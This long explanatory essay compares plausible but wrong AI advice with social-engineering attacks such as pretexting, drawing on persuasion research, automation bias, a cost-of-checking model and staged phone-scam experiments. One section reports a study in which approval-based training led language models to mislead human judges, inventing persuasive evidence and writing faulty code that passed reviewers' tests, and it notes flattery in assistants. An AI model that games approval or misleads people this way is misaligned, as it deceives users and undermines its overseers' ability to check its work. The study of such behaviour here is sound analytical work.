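# When wrong AI advice works like a social engineering attack with no attacker behind it

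## What social engineering is and how wrong AI advice can resemble it

Social engineering means getting people to reveal information or take harmful actions by manipulating them rather than by breaking technology. An employee who already has the password, the payment authority or access to the customer database does the damage, usually believing the action is part of the job. The most familiar form is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message posing as a legitimate sender and asks the reader to open a link, an attachment or a login page. The story in the message, such as a change to the holiday policy, is called the lure. Many organisations run phishing simulations, in which they send fake phishing messages to their own staff to see who clicks. In pretexting, the attacker invents an identity or situation to make a request seem legitimate, often over the phone.

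A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants, can cause the same result without anyone trying to. For example, an engineer might ask an assistant how to fix a permissions error, follow its clear instructions and expose company data. Here, wrong AI advice means a plausible but mistaken suggestion from a language model that nobody intended to be misleading. Such advice has played a part in incidents at Meta and Amazon.

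### A pretexting call, and its counterpart

Suppose an attacker targets a mid-sized insurer. The attacker first spends an afternoon reading the company's website and its employees' public profiles, and learns that the insurer is moving its email to a new provider, that a man named Reyes runs the help desk, and that a claims handler named Dana started three weeks ago.

The attacker then takes on an invented role, calling Dana and claiming to work for Reyes. The attacker says her mailbox is one of several that failed to move, and starts with a small request, asking her to confirm her username. A moment later, the attacker asks for the six-digit login code that has just arrived on her phone.

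The last step is compliance, which means doing what a person or system asks or suggests, whatever one privately believes. Dana may well have found the request odd, but she reads out the code, and the caller gets into her account. She could have hung up and rung the help desk on the number in the company directory. Confirming a request through a separate channel from the one it arrived on is called out-of-band verification. But the caller's role had already made that check seem unnecessary.

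Suppose an engineer at the same insurer asks an AI assistant why a partner firm cannot open a shared folder. The assistant recommends opening the folder to anyone who has the link and gives the command. The engineer runs it, which makes the claims files public. No one had to research the project, because the engineer included its details with the question. No one had to invent a role either, because the employer chose the tool and put it on the engineer's computer. The request came as a recommendation that the engineer had asked for. Only the compliance looks the same as in Dana's case.

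Another difference is that the caller approached Dana, whereas the engineer approached the assistant. Attackers have long known the value of having the victim make contact first. In reverse social engineering, the attacker creates a problem and waits for the victim to call for help, on the theory that people seldom doubt a helper they contacted themselves.

Some assistants are also agents, language models that can take actions such as running commands or posting messages, as well as answer questions. With an agent, the engineer doesn't have to type the command. The agent displays an approval prompt, a request for permission to take a specific action, and the engineer only has to click to comply.

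### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Grammar, tone and the usual shape of a helpful answer recur in billions of sentences, so the model has plenty of examples to learn from. A particular fact, such as the name of one setting in last spring's release of a database, may occur in only a handful of sentences or in none. The model will still produce a continuation, most likely one that looks like the name of a setting. People who are out of their depth tend to hesitate or grow vague, but a model can write as fluently as it does when it has the right answer.

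The way tests are scored can make matters worse. Let *p* be the probability that a model's best guess is right. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, a guess earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than zero only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers who tune their models to do well on the first kind of test should expect those models to guess when they are unsure.

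Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models, runs a test of the second kind. The test consists of factual questions from business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones, and neither rewards nor penalises refusals. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). The rate is therefore a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers.

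The leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November the firm tested two newer OpenAI models and found rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The newer Astra guesses more often than the one it replaced, even though only one other model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered a larger share of questions correctly.

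These rates can be converted into wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 in every hundred correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42 is about 5 wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. Opus therefore had more right answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in fourteen of Carbon's answers and one in five of Opus's would have misled a user who took them all at face value.

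The test shows that several of the best models, when they lack the right answer, give a wrong one about half the time. Those last figures shouldn't be applied to office work, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that models found too easy, which makes failures more common on the test than in routine work. Recalling a fact is also a different task from advising on a folder's permissions.

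Whether a wrong answer does harm then depends on the person reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for information. A person can have this bias for years without harm if the aid happens to be right. Overreliance is following a system's wrong output when a reasonable check would have revealed the error. The insurer's engineer over-relied if a glance at the folder's sharing settings would have shown that anyone could now read it, but was merely unlucky if no reasonable check would have revealed the mistake. Better models do not necessarily solve the problem, because as errors become rarer, a person must make more checks to find one, and each check will seem more pointless.

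### Does social engineering require intent?

Social engineering, as usually defined, requires someone who deceives on purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2017), describes it as deceiving someone into giving up sensitive information, allowing unauthorised access or committing fraud, by first winning that person's trust. A model's mistake may also leave the engineer with a false belief, but no one intended it.

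Some definitions are looser. Christopher Hadnagy, a consultant who stages such attacks for companies that want to test themselves, counts any act that influences a person to take an action, whether or not the action is in that person's interest. The definition in his *Social Engineering: The Science of Human Hacking* (2018) therefore covers benign persuasion as well as fraud, and it might cover a model's confident recommendation. But it also covers almost any other kind of influence, including a good advertisement and a doctor's advice to stop smoking. The narrower definition is more useful, and under it wrong AI advice is not social engineering, although it can work in a similar way.

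Intent also helps an attack succeed, so its absence should make a practical difference. Dana's caller chose her because she was new, and asked for the one thing that would open her account. A model makes errors wherever its training is inadequate, and most of them will affect something that hardly matters. An attacker who fails with Dana can try a better story on her colleague the next morning, while an unintentional error does not adapt to defences. However, an attacker can make only so many calls in a day and risks exposure with each, whereas an assistant answers questions from the whole company all day, with management's approval.

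Developers commonly adjust their models based on which answers human raters prefer, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident. Over many rounds, this could select for a convincing manner, much as an attacker's trial and error selects for a convincing lure, even though no one involved meant to deceive anybody. It would be odd to call the outcome an attack, but "accident" does not describe it perfectly either.

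All this affects who is to blame, which matters to courts and to employers deciding whom to discipline. But the comparison between wrong AI advice and social engineering is about their effects and mechanisms, so whether it holds does not depend on who is at fault.

### Who draws the comparison

Security practitioners have already drawn this comparison. OWASP is an open community of security specialists, known for its ranked lists of the most serious risks in various kinds of software. On 10 December 2025, its generative AI project published the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which lists risks for AI agents. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025). The ninth entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation".

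Although the entry's title suggests that someone is doing the exploiting, its summary in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* mentions no such person. The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, write that "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". That description also fits an operator who approves a harmful action because of a confident, polished explanation that is wrong without any intent to deceive. Such a case doesn't belong under the tenth entry, on rogue agents, because they reserve that entry for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and a model that is simply wrong isn't concealing anything.

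Still, honest error is not the list's main subject. The threats OWASP highlighted at the launch all involve attackers who subvert agents or the systems around them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a real incident to six of the ten entries, but ASI09 is among the four without one, so readers have to imagine the typical case themselves.

Companies differ on whether the OWASP entry requires an attacker. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who "exploit user overtrust" through deception, emotional manipulation or made-up explanations. Microsoft's one-line summary describes the risk as the abuse of users' trust and deference to authority to get unsafe approvals, and abuse usually implies an attacker. A training lesson from the security company Snyk covers attackers "or faulty agents", and traces the risk to decades of research on automation bias,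 most of which involved no adversary. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists over-reliance on confident recommendations among the causes, but describes manipulation through prompts as what turns those causes into harm. OWASP's own summary seems to cover honest error, though much of the industry seems to have adopted the entry with an attacker in mind.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes a situation closer to that of the insurer's engineer in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*. A phishing email comes from a stranger and has to look legitimate, he writes, but advice from a tool that has been useful every day "arrives with credibility already established". He thinks this trust magnifies the damage from a compromised agent, a poisoned model or a "misaligned recommendation". The first two imply an attacker, but a tool that no one has tampered with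 can also make a bad recommendation. He adds that employees have even less reason to question a tool that their own organisation chose, and that standard awareness training covers only people who deceive other people, through methods such as phishing and pretexting.

Zeltser also argues that wrong AI advice leaves investigators less evidence than a social engineering attack does. A phishing email stays in an inbox, and a pretexting call appears in the phone records. When an employee acts on an AI assistant's recommendation, the logs show an authorised person taking a permitted action, but they seldom link that action to the assistant. If Zeltser is right, wrong AI advice will be undercounted because many cases will be recorded as ordinary human error.

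However, Zeltser's essay offers little evidence. It cites a large survey in which 66% of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, but these self-reported habits cannot establish that people would follow a trusted tool where they would have refused a plausible stranger. OWASP's list is a considered judgement by experts, not a measurement. Both propose remedies, including confirmation steps for high-impact actions, that assume wrong AI advice does resemble social engineering.

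Testing that likeness means answering three questions. The first is whether the same mechanism led Dana to read out the code and the engineer to run the command. The second is whether the same people and workflows are exposed to both problems. If they are, a company's record of who falls for phishing would help it predict who will act on wrong AI advice. The third is whether defences against social engineering also work against an error that has no attacker behind it.

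## Why people comply with a pretext and why they follow a machine

Two bodies of research bear on whether the same mechanism led Dana to read out the code and the engineer to run the command. Psychologists of persuasion and deception have long studied people in Dana's position. Automation researchers have studied people more like the engineer, mainly pilots and control-room operators who followed a faulty aid. Their findings lead to different predictions about wrong AI advice.

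### Cues and careful thought

The best-known list of what makes people comply comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied the methods of salespeople, fundraisers and other professional persuaders. Cialdini's persuasion principles are authority, social proof, liking, reciprocity, commitment and scarcity. People tend to go along with an apparent expert, with what others are doing and with someone they like. They also tend to return favours, stay consistent with what they have already agreed to, and want something more when it is about to run out. Dana's caller used at least three of these principles within a few minutes. The caller used Reyes's name for authority and the other failed mailboxes for social proof, then drew on commitment by asking Dana a harmless question about her username, which made the next request easier to grant.

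The same cue can sway one person and not another, which the list does not explain. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo addressed this problem in the 1980s with the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking a message through. EBSCO's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes two ways people form an attitude: they weigh the arguments (the central route) or rely on surface cues (the peripheral route). *Mental States*, a paper on why people comply with scams, explains that people take the central route only if they have both the motivation and the ability. Otherwise they judge by cues such as who sent the message.

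The engineer at the insurer asked the assistant about folder permissions because they did not know the answer. They therefore had little ability to judge the reply, and the model predicts that cues would determine whether they trusted it. A language model's answers contain many such cues. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust answers that contain references, even fabricated ones, and lose that trust if they look the references up. Good structure and a confident tone also tend to increase trust. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) describes a related habit, the "Fluency Trap", in which people judge a text's origin by its detail and fluency instead of by verified information about its source.

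A warning about high stakes should therefore help less than one might hope. It raises motivation, but a novice who reads a dangerous command three times still doesn't know what it does. People who enjoy effortful thinking should do somewhat better, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion. If people were weighing arguments, true ones should win more often than false ones, but in the same experiments this happened only among participants who were already very confident of their own answer.

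### Belief as the default

Both routes of the elaboration likelihood model assume that the reader is evaluating something. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, doubts that people usually do. In his truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them, without thinking of deception, unless something triggers suspicion.

The theory grew out of laboratory studies in which people watch or read statements and judge which are true. They average 54% correct, compared with 50% for guessing (Levine, *When to believe lies*), and they believe more often than they doubt, even after a warning that some of the statements are false. But Levine thinks these studies overstate how well people detect lies, because asking people to look for lies is itself a trigger for suspicion. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) prefers the example of psychology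 experiments, which often include an assistant posing as a volunteer. The real volunteers almost never suspect it, so their detection rate is close to zero. This is essentially pretexting, and the near-zero rate seems a better guide to Dana's situation than the 54%.

Levine at first attributed the bias toward believing others to lazy thinking, but now argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that it is functional, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down if listeners had to vet every sentence.

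Levine's theory suggests that wrong AI advice will often escape suspicion, because many of the triggers concern motive, such as noticing that the speaker would gain from a lie. An engineer who wonders why the assistant would lie will correctly conclude that it has no reason to, and will be misled anyway. The default Levine describes is a belief that the speaker is honest, but the engineer needed to doubt the assistant's competence. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* applies the theory to politicians who believe their own errors, and points out that under most definitions a false statement made without deceptive intent is not a lie.

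Levine's work on demeanour shows that some people seem honest when they are honest and shifty when they are not, and almost everyone reads them correctly. Others are smooth liars or awkward truth-tellers, and almost everyone misjudges them. A language model that writes equally well whether it is right or wrong gives readers no such cues, so they have to judge the content of its answer. Levine also finds that people detect lies much better than laboratory studies suggest when they can check facts, judge plausibility and draw on what they already know. People who know the subject should therefore catch wrong AI advice fairly often, though they have less need to ask for advice.

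Not everyone accepts that belief is the default online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information, which is a real difficulty for a general theory of credulity. However, studies of this kind ask participants to rate whether items are true, which prompts doubt, and a contested news story is very different from an answer about folder permissions that the reader has just requested. The engineer's situation seems closer to the one Levine describes than to the news reader's.

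### Habit

Some phishing victims open an attachment out of habit, without forming any belief about it. Arun Vishwanath, who studied phishing by staging attacks on unsuspecting people, built a model that includes such habits as a separate factor.

Vishwanath, Harrison and Ng (2016) write in *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility* that most training programmes teach people to spot deceptive emails, on the assumption that victims think badly. They note that the benefit wears off because people soon return to their old email habits. Vishwanath told the University at Buffalo, in *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016), that people often fall victim within hours of finishing the training.

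The model has a thinking part and an automatic part. In the thinking part, people's beliefs about online risk affect how suspicious they are, both directly and by changing how carefully they read. According to *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, someone who thinks email is dangerous reads more systematically and so notices more signs of fraud. These beliefs can be specific, such as whether a PDF is safer than a Word document or an iPhone is safer than an Android phone (Vishwanath, *Blunting The Phishers Spear*). In the automatic part, habits such as checking email ritually or typing in a password whenever a box appears lead people to click with little thought.

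For wrong AI advice, the equivalent of the PDF belief might be "the company's own assistant is safe", and the equivalent of the password box is the command that an engineer copies from a chat window into a terminal forty times a day. The model predicts that heavy users will be more exposed than their knowledge would suggest, and that the effect of a one-off course on AI errors will fade, as it does with phishing courses. Unlike the other theories of deception, it also predicts that an engineer could sincerely believe that assistants make mistakes, explain why, and still paste the next command without reading it.

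### Attention and automation

The rival account comes from experiments on people working with automated aids, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Until then, researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately. Complacency means not watching an automated system closely enough to notice when it fails. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and in an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The insurer's engineer committed an error of commission. It would have been an error of omission if the engineer had asked the assistant to review the folder's settings and assumed they were fine because its reply didn't mention public access.

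Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both failings depend on how people allocate their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the automated one competes with the manual ones for attention. In one line of experiments, volunteers at a simulated flight deck missed many failures of an automated engine monitor while they were also steering and managing fuel, but caught nearly all of them when watching the engines was their only job. They had moved their limited attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, without being persuaded of anything. Because nothing usually goes wrong when an operator stops checking, each uneventful hour makes it seem safer to check less.

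Some people follow the aid even after looking at information that contradicts it, apparently because they do not pay enough attention to process what they see. Both experts and beginners are susceptible, and neither practice nor instruction reliably removes the problem.

If this account is right, wrong AI advice will do the most harm to busy people who use a good assistant, and expertise will protect them less than Levine's theory implies. The wording of the advice should also matter fairly little, since pilots over-relied on an engine monitor that had no tone of voice.

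### Which cues a model's answer carries

If persuasion does play a part, it matters which of a con artist's cues also appear in an ordinary answer from an assistant. The table compares the two. It includes threat and false identity, which are not on Cialdini's list, because they are so common in pretexts that leaving them out would make the resemblance look closer than it is.

| Cue | In a pretexting call | In an ordinary model answer |
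|---|---|---|
| Authority: expert tone | Caller uses the help desk's jargon | Carries it: technical, orderly, confident |
| Authority: employer branding | Caller borrows a manager's name | Carries it when the employer supplies the tool |
| Liking: flattery | Caller is friendly and sympathetic | Often carries it: praise, agreement with the user |
| Commitment: small steps | Username first, login code second | Often carries it: numbered steps, one command at a time |
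| Reciprocity | Caller offers to fix a problem | Carries it in part: the assistant has helped before |
| Social proof | "Several mailboxes failed to move" | Sometimes carries it: "the standard approach is..." |
| Scarcity and urgency | The code is about to expire | Usually lacks it |
| Threat | The employee will lose access | Usually lacks it |
| False identity | Essential to the call | Usually lacks it |

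Authority is the cue that assistants display most fully. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "expert mimicry" for the citations, assertive phrasing and structured responses that make a model seem like a specialist. The employer's logo on an assistant adds the employer's authority, which an attacker can get only by impersonation. Research on authority in staged attacks mostly concerns impersonation, so the effects it measures may differ in size from those of authority that the employer has actually granted.

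Flattery also matters, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues it was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. However, the chatbots in those experiments were told to argue for an assigned answer, so their flattery served that goal, much as a con artist's does. An everyday assistant compliments the user's question whether or not its answer is right.

Stepwise commitment works a little differently with a machine. By the seventh step of the assistant's instructions, the engineer has run six commands that worked as predicted, and stopping would leave the job half done. But unlike Dana's username, the six successes are also real evidence that the instructions are good.

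The missing urgency is harder to interpret, because researchers disagree about what urgency does. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* describes work in which urgent wording draws readers' attention away from the sender, grammar and spelling, but also notes studies in which it made no difference to how people processed the email. *Why do people get phished?*, an earlier study by Vishwanath and others, found that urgent wording made people process the message more, but adds that the extra effort may distract them from the signs of fraud. Either way, awareness courses teach employees to look for urgency, threats and strange senders, so even an employee who has learned this perfectly will find nothing suspicious in wrong AI advice.

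### What changes without an attacker

Nobody targeted the engineer or shaped the mistake to suit the engineer's weaknesses, but a model's errors can still often coincide with the user's ignorance. People ask assistants about things they do not know, and a model is most likely to be wrong about obscure things. An unusual setting in a little-used product is likely to be both obscure and unfamiliar to the user.

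The assistant's lack of purpose is clearer when the victim pushes back. If Dana had asked whether this was really necessary, the caller would have had an answer ready, because the caller wanted the code. An assistant asked "are you sure?" has no stake in the outcome, and may defend its mistake with new reasons or withdraw it. The question is therefore more useful with an assistant than with a fraud, but it is still a poor test, because a model that tends to agree with users may also withdraw a correct answer.

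The user also starts the exchange. *Mental States* outlines one account of how people discover deception, in which a person first notices that some cue differs from what they expected. An answer to one's own question, in the usual window and format, offers hardly any chance to notice such a mismatch, unlike an unexpected phone call. But the engineer has advantages that Dana lacked. No one is waiting on the line, and the engineer can ask again tomorrow, ask a colleague, or try the command on an empty folder. According to the elaboration likelihood model, this should leave more room for careful thought, if anything prompts the engineer to use it.

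The largest difference is that the assistant is usually right. A stranger who phones to ask for a login code is nearly always a fraud, so people lose almost nothing by always refusing. Someone who distrusted everything a good assistant said would reject a lot of good advice. Levine finds that suspicion makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel in laboratory tests. Those tests usually contain about as many lies as truths, so when most of the advice is right, the losses would outweigh the gains.

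Suspicion can make a reader less accurate when most statements are true, as an invented example shows. Suppose a trusting reader accepts 90% of true statements and rejects 30% of false ones, while a suspicious reader accepts 75% and rejects 45%. With equal numbers of truths and falsehoods, both are right 60% of the time. If 98% of the statements are true, the trusting reader is right 88.8% of the time and the suspicious one 74.4%. In every thousand statements, the suspicious reader rejects three more falsehoods but also 147 more truths. On these figures, an employee who learned to treat the assistant like a stranger on the phone would be right to stop, and would soon do so.

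### When checking pays

Since neither constant trust nor constant suspicion works, the sensible course is to check some answers and not others. A simple rule identifies which. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the error rate is 2% and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. If a mistake would cause an hour of rework, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes, so the engineer should skip it. If a mistake would expose the claims files and take up 200 hours of the company's time, the same check saves an average of 192 minutes, and the engineer should do it. The check breaks even when a mistake would take up a little over five hours.

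But people form a habit from the common cases instead of working through this sum for each answer. If the engineer asks a hundred small questions for every large one, checking all 101 answers would take 505 minutes and save 288 on average. Never checking is therefore better than always checking, unless more than about one request in 47 is a large one. Checking only the large task is better than either, since it takes five minutes and saves 192. But the engineer has to notice which task is the large one, and opening a folder to a partner looks much like the previous hundred jobs.

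Experience won't necessarily correct the habit. At an error rate of 2%, an engineer who skips the check on a large task will see nothing go wrong 49 times out of 50. Some errors also go unnoticed for months, as a folder mistakenly made public may. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to discount a bad assistant only when they received the correct answers afterwards, which seldom happens in offices.

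The 2% and the size of the loss both deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The 2% is an average over all questions. If the rate for obscure settings is 20%, the check is worth 9.6 minutes even when only an hour is at stake. The loss may also fall mostly on other people. If the engineer bears a hundredth of those 200 hours, the check is worth less than two minutes to the engineer and 192 minutes to everyone together. An engineer who skips the check may have calculated correctly but counted only their own share of the loss.

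### Four explanations

The simplest position is that the same mechanism misled Dana and the engineer. Neither could judge the request on its merits, so both relied on the apparent standing of its source, and nothing made either of them suspicious. The theories of persuasion can explain this from facts about the reader and the message, without considering the sender's intentions. A forged signature and a sincere mistake on headed paper can mislead a clerk in the same way. The weakness of this position is its breadth. A patient who follows a doctor's good advice also relies on the doctor's standing, so the shared mechanism may amount to little more than the fact that people take advice. To be useful, the position has to predict that the same people who comply with a pretext will also follow wrong advice from a machine.

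A researcher on automation could reply that persuasion isn't needed to explain why people follow a machine. People relied too much on alarms and autopilots long before machines could flatter them, and they did so when they were busy and the aid was reliable. The engineer fits both conditions, but Dana hardly does, since she had known her caller for two minutes. If this is right, engineers' workload tells a company more about their risk of following wrong AI advice than their phishing test results do.

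The experiments by Jones and colleagues give evidence both for and against this view. A good track record raised people's reliance on a chatbot about as much as it raised their reliance on a bare hint with no conversation, as one would expect if people simply learn how reliable a signal is. But conversations persuaded people substantially more than bare hints did. Attention and track record therefore seem to explain why the engineer did not check the answer, but not fully why the answer was persuasive.

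Others object to calling the engineer's behaviour a bias. By the checking rule, people usually have good reason when they leave an answer unchecked, and Levine makes a similar case for trust between people. On this view, the fault lies with the employer, which chose the tool, presented it as authoritative, rewarded quick work and let a single keystroke run a command that could publish customer files. Ibrahim and colleagues offer some support for this. They say reliance depends on how correct users think the model is, how correct they think they would be alone, and what is at stake. They also note that frictionless interfaces and organisations that treat AI as authoritative can signal that oversight is unnecessary, and an engineer who receives that signal every day is hardly irrational to act on it.

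This argument is convincing for the hundred small questions. It is weaker for the large one, where anyone except perhaps the engineer would say a five-minute look was worth hours. Still, much of the responsibility seems to belong to the employer, who is better placed than the engineer to make a large task look different from a small one.

### Training that rewards convincing errors

The remaining position, which is about the model rather than the reader, is that training on human approval selects for convincing errors, something an attacker would otherwise have to do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. When raters cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, both earn the same reward.

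Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody instructs the model to deceive. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues compared judgements of the same models before and after the training, without telling participants which version had produced an answer.

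After the model was trained, people approved of its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward imitated human judgements of the same kind of task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward came from a public website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so readers guessing at random would have accepted only about half of the trained model's wrong answers.

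The readers and programmers were no less careful with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Training had changed the model's errors. Before training, the model could defend a wrong answer and end up endorsing the other one. Afterwards its wrong arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more persuasive. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the programmers wrote, whereas the earlier version's usually failed the first.

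Training lowered *d* in the checking rule. The students caught about 70% of faulty programs before it and 52% after. With a 2% error rate and a ten-minute check, checking becomes worthwhile only when an error would lose someone about 16 hours, up from about 12. When errors are more convincing, people miss more of them when they check and have less reason to check at all.

The experiment is limited as evidence about assistants now in use. The models were small even by 2024 standards. The reading task gave people far too little time to read the passage properly, though office workers are often just as rushed. In the programming task, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests. This stood in for human approval, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to write a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled people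 far less often. Developers can reward correctness directly in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the result. A computer can't check advice on whether to give a partner firm access to a folder in the same way, so human approval is likely to keep shaping that advice.

Later work describes a similar risk in newer systems but doesn't measure it in the same way. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often produce responses that are more structured and "superficially persuasive", according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The survey also notes that the same reasoning ability can help detect errors in some complex tasks.

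Approval training can therefore make a model's wrong answers as polished as an attacker's rehearsed story, but it doesn't give the model the attacker's aim. Wen and colleagues found a further difference when they tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing would score 50%. It did little better than guessing on the models that had accidentally learned to mislead people.

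## Staged attacks by phone and in person

Surveys are a poor way to find out who would comply with a pretext. In one survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, none said they would install software if a stranger phoned and asked them to, and only 3% said they would give a stranger their office key. Jan-Willem Bullée describes the survey in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. When Bullée and others staged these attacks on staff at the University of Twente, 40% installed the software and 59% handed over the key.

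In a staged attack, researchers play the attacker and count how many employees comply with a plausible live request during the working day. None of the experiments below involved a language model. They show how readily people follow plausible instructions and what makes them more or less likely to comply, but the instructions nearly always came from someone the employee had never met.

### A call about spam

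On a Monday in term time, four students phoned 48 researchers in one building at Twente. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, reprints the script. The caller gave a name, said "we" had discovered that the employee's PC was sending out spam because of a malicious program running in the background, and asked whether the PC had been a bit slower lately. The caller said that it was nothing to be ashamed of, that three other people had already been helped that morning, and that the fix would take two or three minutes. The caller then pointed the employee to a link in a chat window, asked for their staff number as a "validation code", and had them download a file, run it and read out a completion code.

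Apart from the false identity, the call closely resembles an ordinary troubleshooting answer. When the insurer's engineer describes a fault, the assistant names a likely cause, often adds that the problem is common and easy to fix, and gives a command to run. It may then ask for the output, just as the caller asked for the completion code. In both cases, the explanation makes the command seem to follow from the symptom.

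But the caller had to invent the problem as well as the solution, and guessed that the PC had been "a bit slower lately", which would sound plausible in almost any office. The engineer brings a real fault to the assistant, so the explanation starts from something the engineer knows to be true. An employee who doubted the caller could ask whether there was any spam at all, but the engineer has no equally easy way to find out that the assistant is wrong.

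Before the calls, Bullée and colleagues sent some departments a leaflet on how phone scams work and how to respond. Staff there also received a card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Some departments got these one week ahead and others two weeks ahead.

| Warning | Employees | Ran the software | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 12 | 46.15% |
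| One week before | 11 | 1 | 9.09% |
| Two weeks before | 11 | 6 | 54.55% |

The evidence that the warning worked very well for a week and then not at all is weak, because the 9% is one person in a group of 11. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 41%. Bullée and colleagues report a probability of 0.031 that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the unwarned group and the one-week group. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more person in the one-week group had run the file, even the original test would have given about 0.11. Combining the two warned groups gives 7 of 22, or 32%, which is not reliably different from 46%.

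The way Bullée and colleagues formed the groups could also have made the leaflet look more effective than it was. They assigned the warning to whole departments, and a warned department may already have been more careful than the others. They then counted anyone who did not remember the leaflet as unwarned, but people who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with.

A larger sample supports the warning's effect, though not its timing. *Experimental social engineering* (Bullée, 2017) reports results for 92 people in the telephone experiment. Of the unwarned employees, 40% ran the software, compared with 17.2% of those who had been warned. The thesis also concludes that warning campaigns help only in the short term.

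### How a warning wears off

Simple forgetting can't explain the two-week result, because everyone in that group remembered the leaflet. Bullée and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the material was too abstract for anything in the call to bring it to mind. If so, the employees still had the knowledge but didn't connect it with the helpful caller. This resembles Vishwanath's point that people can know about a danger and still act out of habit. A general reminder that language models make mistakes could fail in the same way, since nothing about a particular wrong answer brings the reminder to mind.

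A study in California found no further decline over a longer period. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told student volunteers to expect a scam call within three months, then phoned 186 of them, posing as campus offices. Although every student had agreed to this, 58 (31%) gave the caller the information requested. The rate was 30% among students called one to two months after the warning and 32% among those called two to three months after it. The warning may have worn off before the first calls, as the Twente result would suggest, or it may never have had much effect. Harris and colleagues had no unwarned group, so they can't tell which.

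Compliance depended far more on what the caller asked for than on the delay. Of 44 students asked for an email address, 33 gave it, but only one of 58 gave a Social Security number, which can be used for identity theft. Even though many of them believed the call, the students evidently weighed the risk of complying, which they could do because the request itself made the danger plain. An engineer may see no such danger in a command to change a folder's permissions, even if it would expose thousands of Social Security numbers.

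Suspicion did not always stop people either. One student asked the caller, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" but gave it later in the call.

### Office keys and personalised emails

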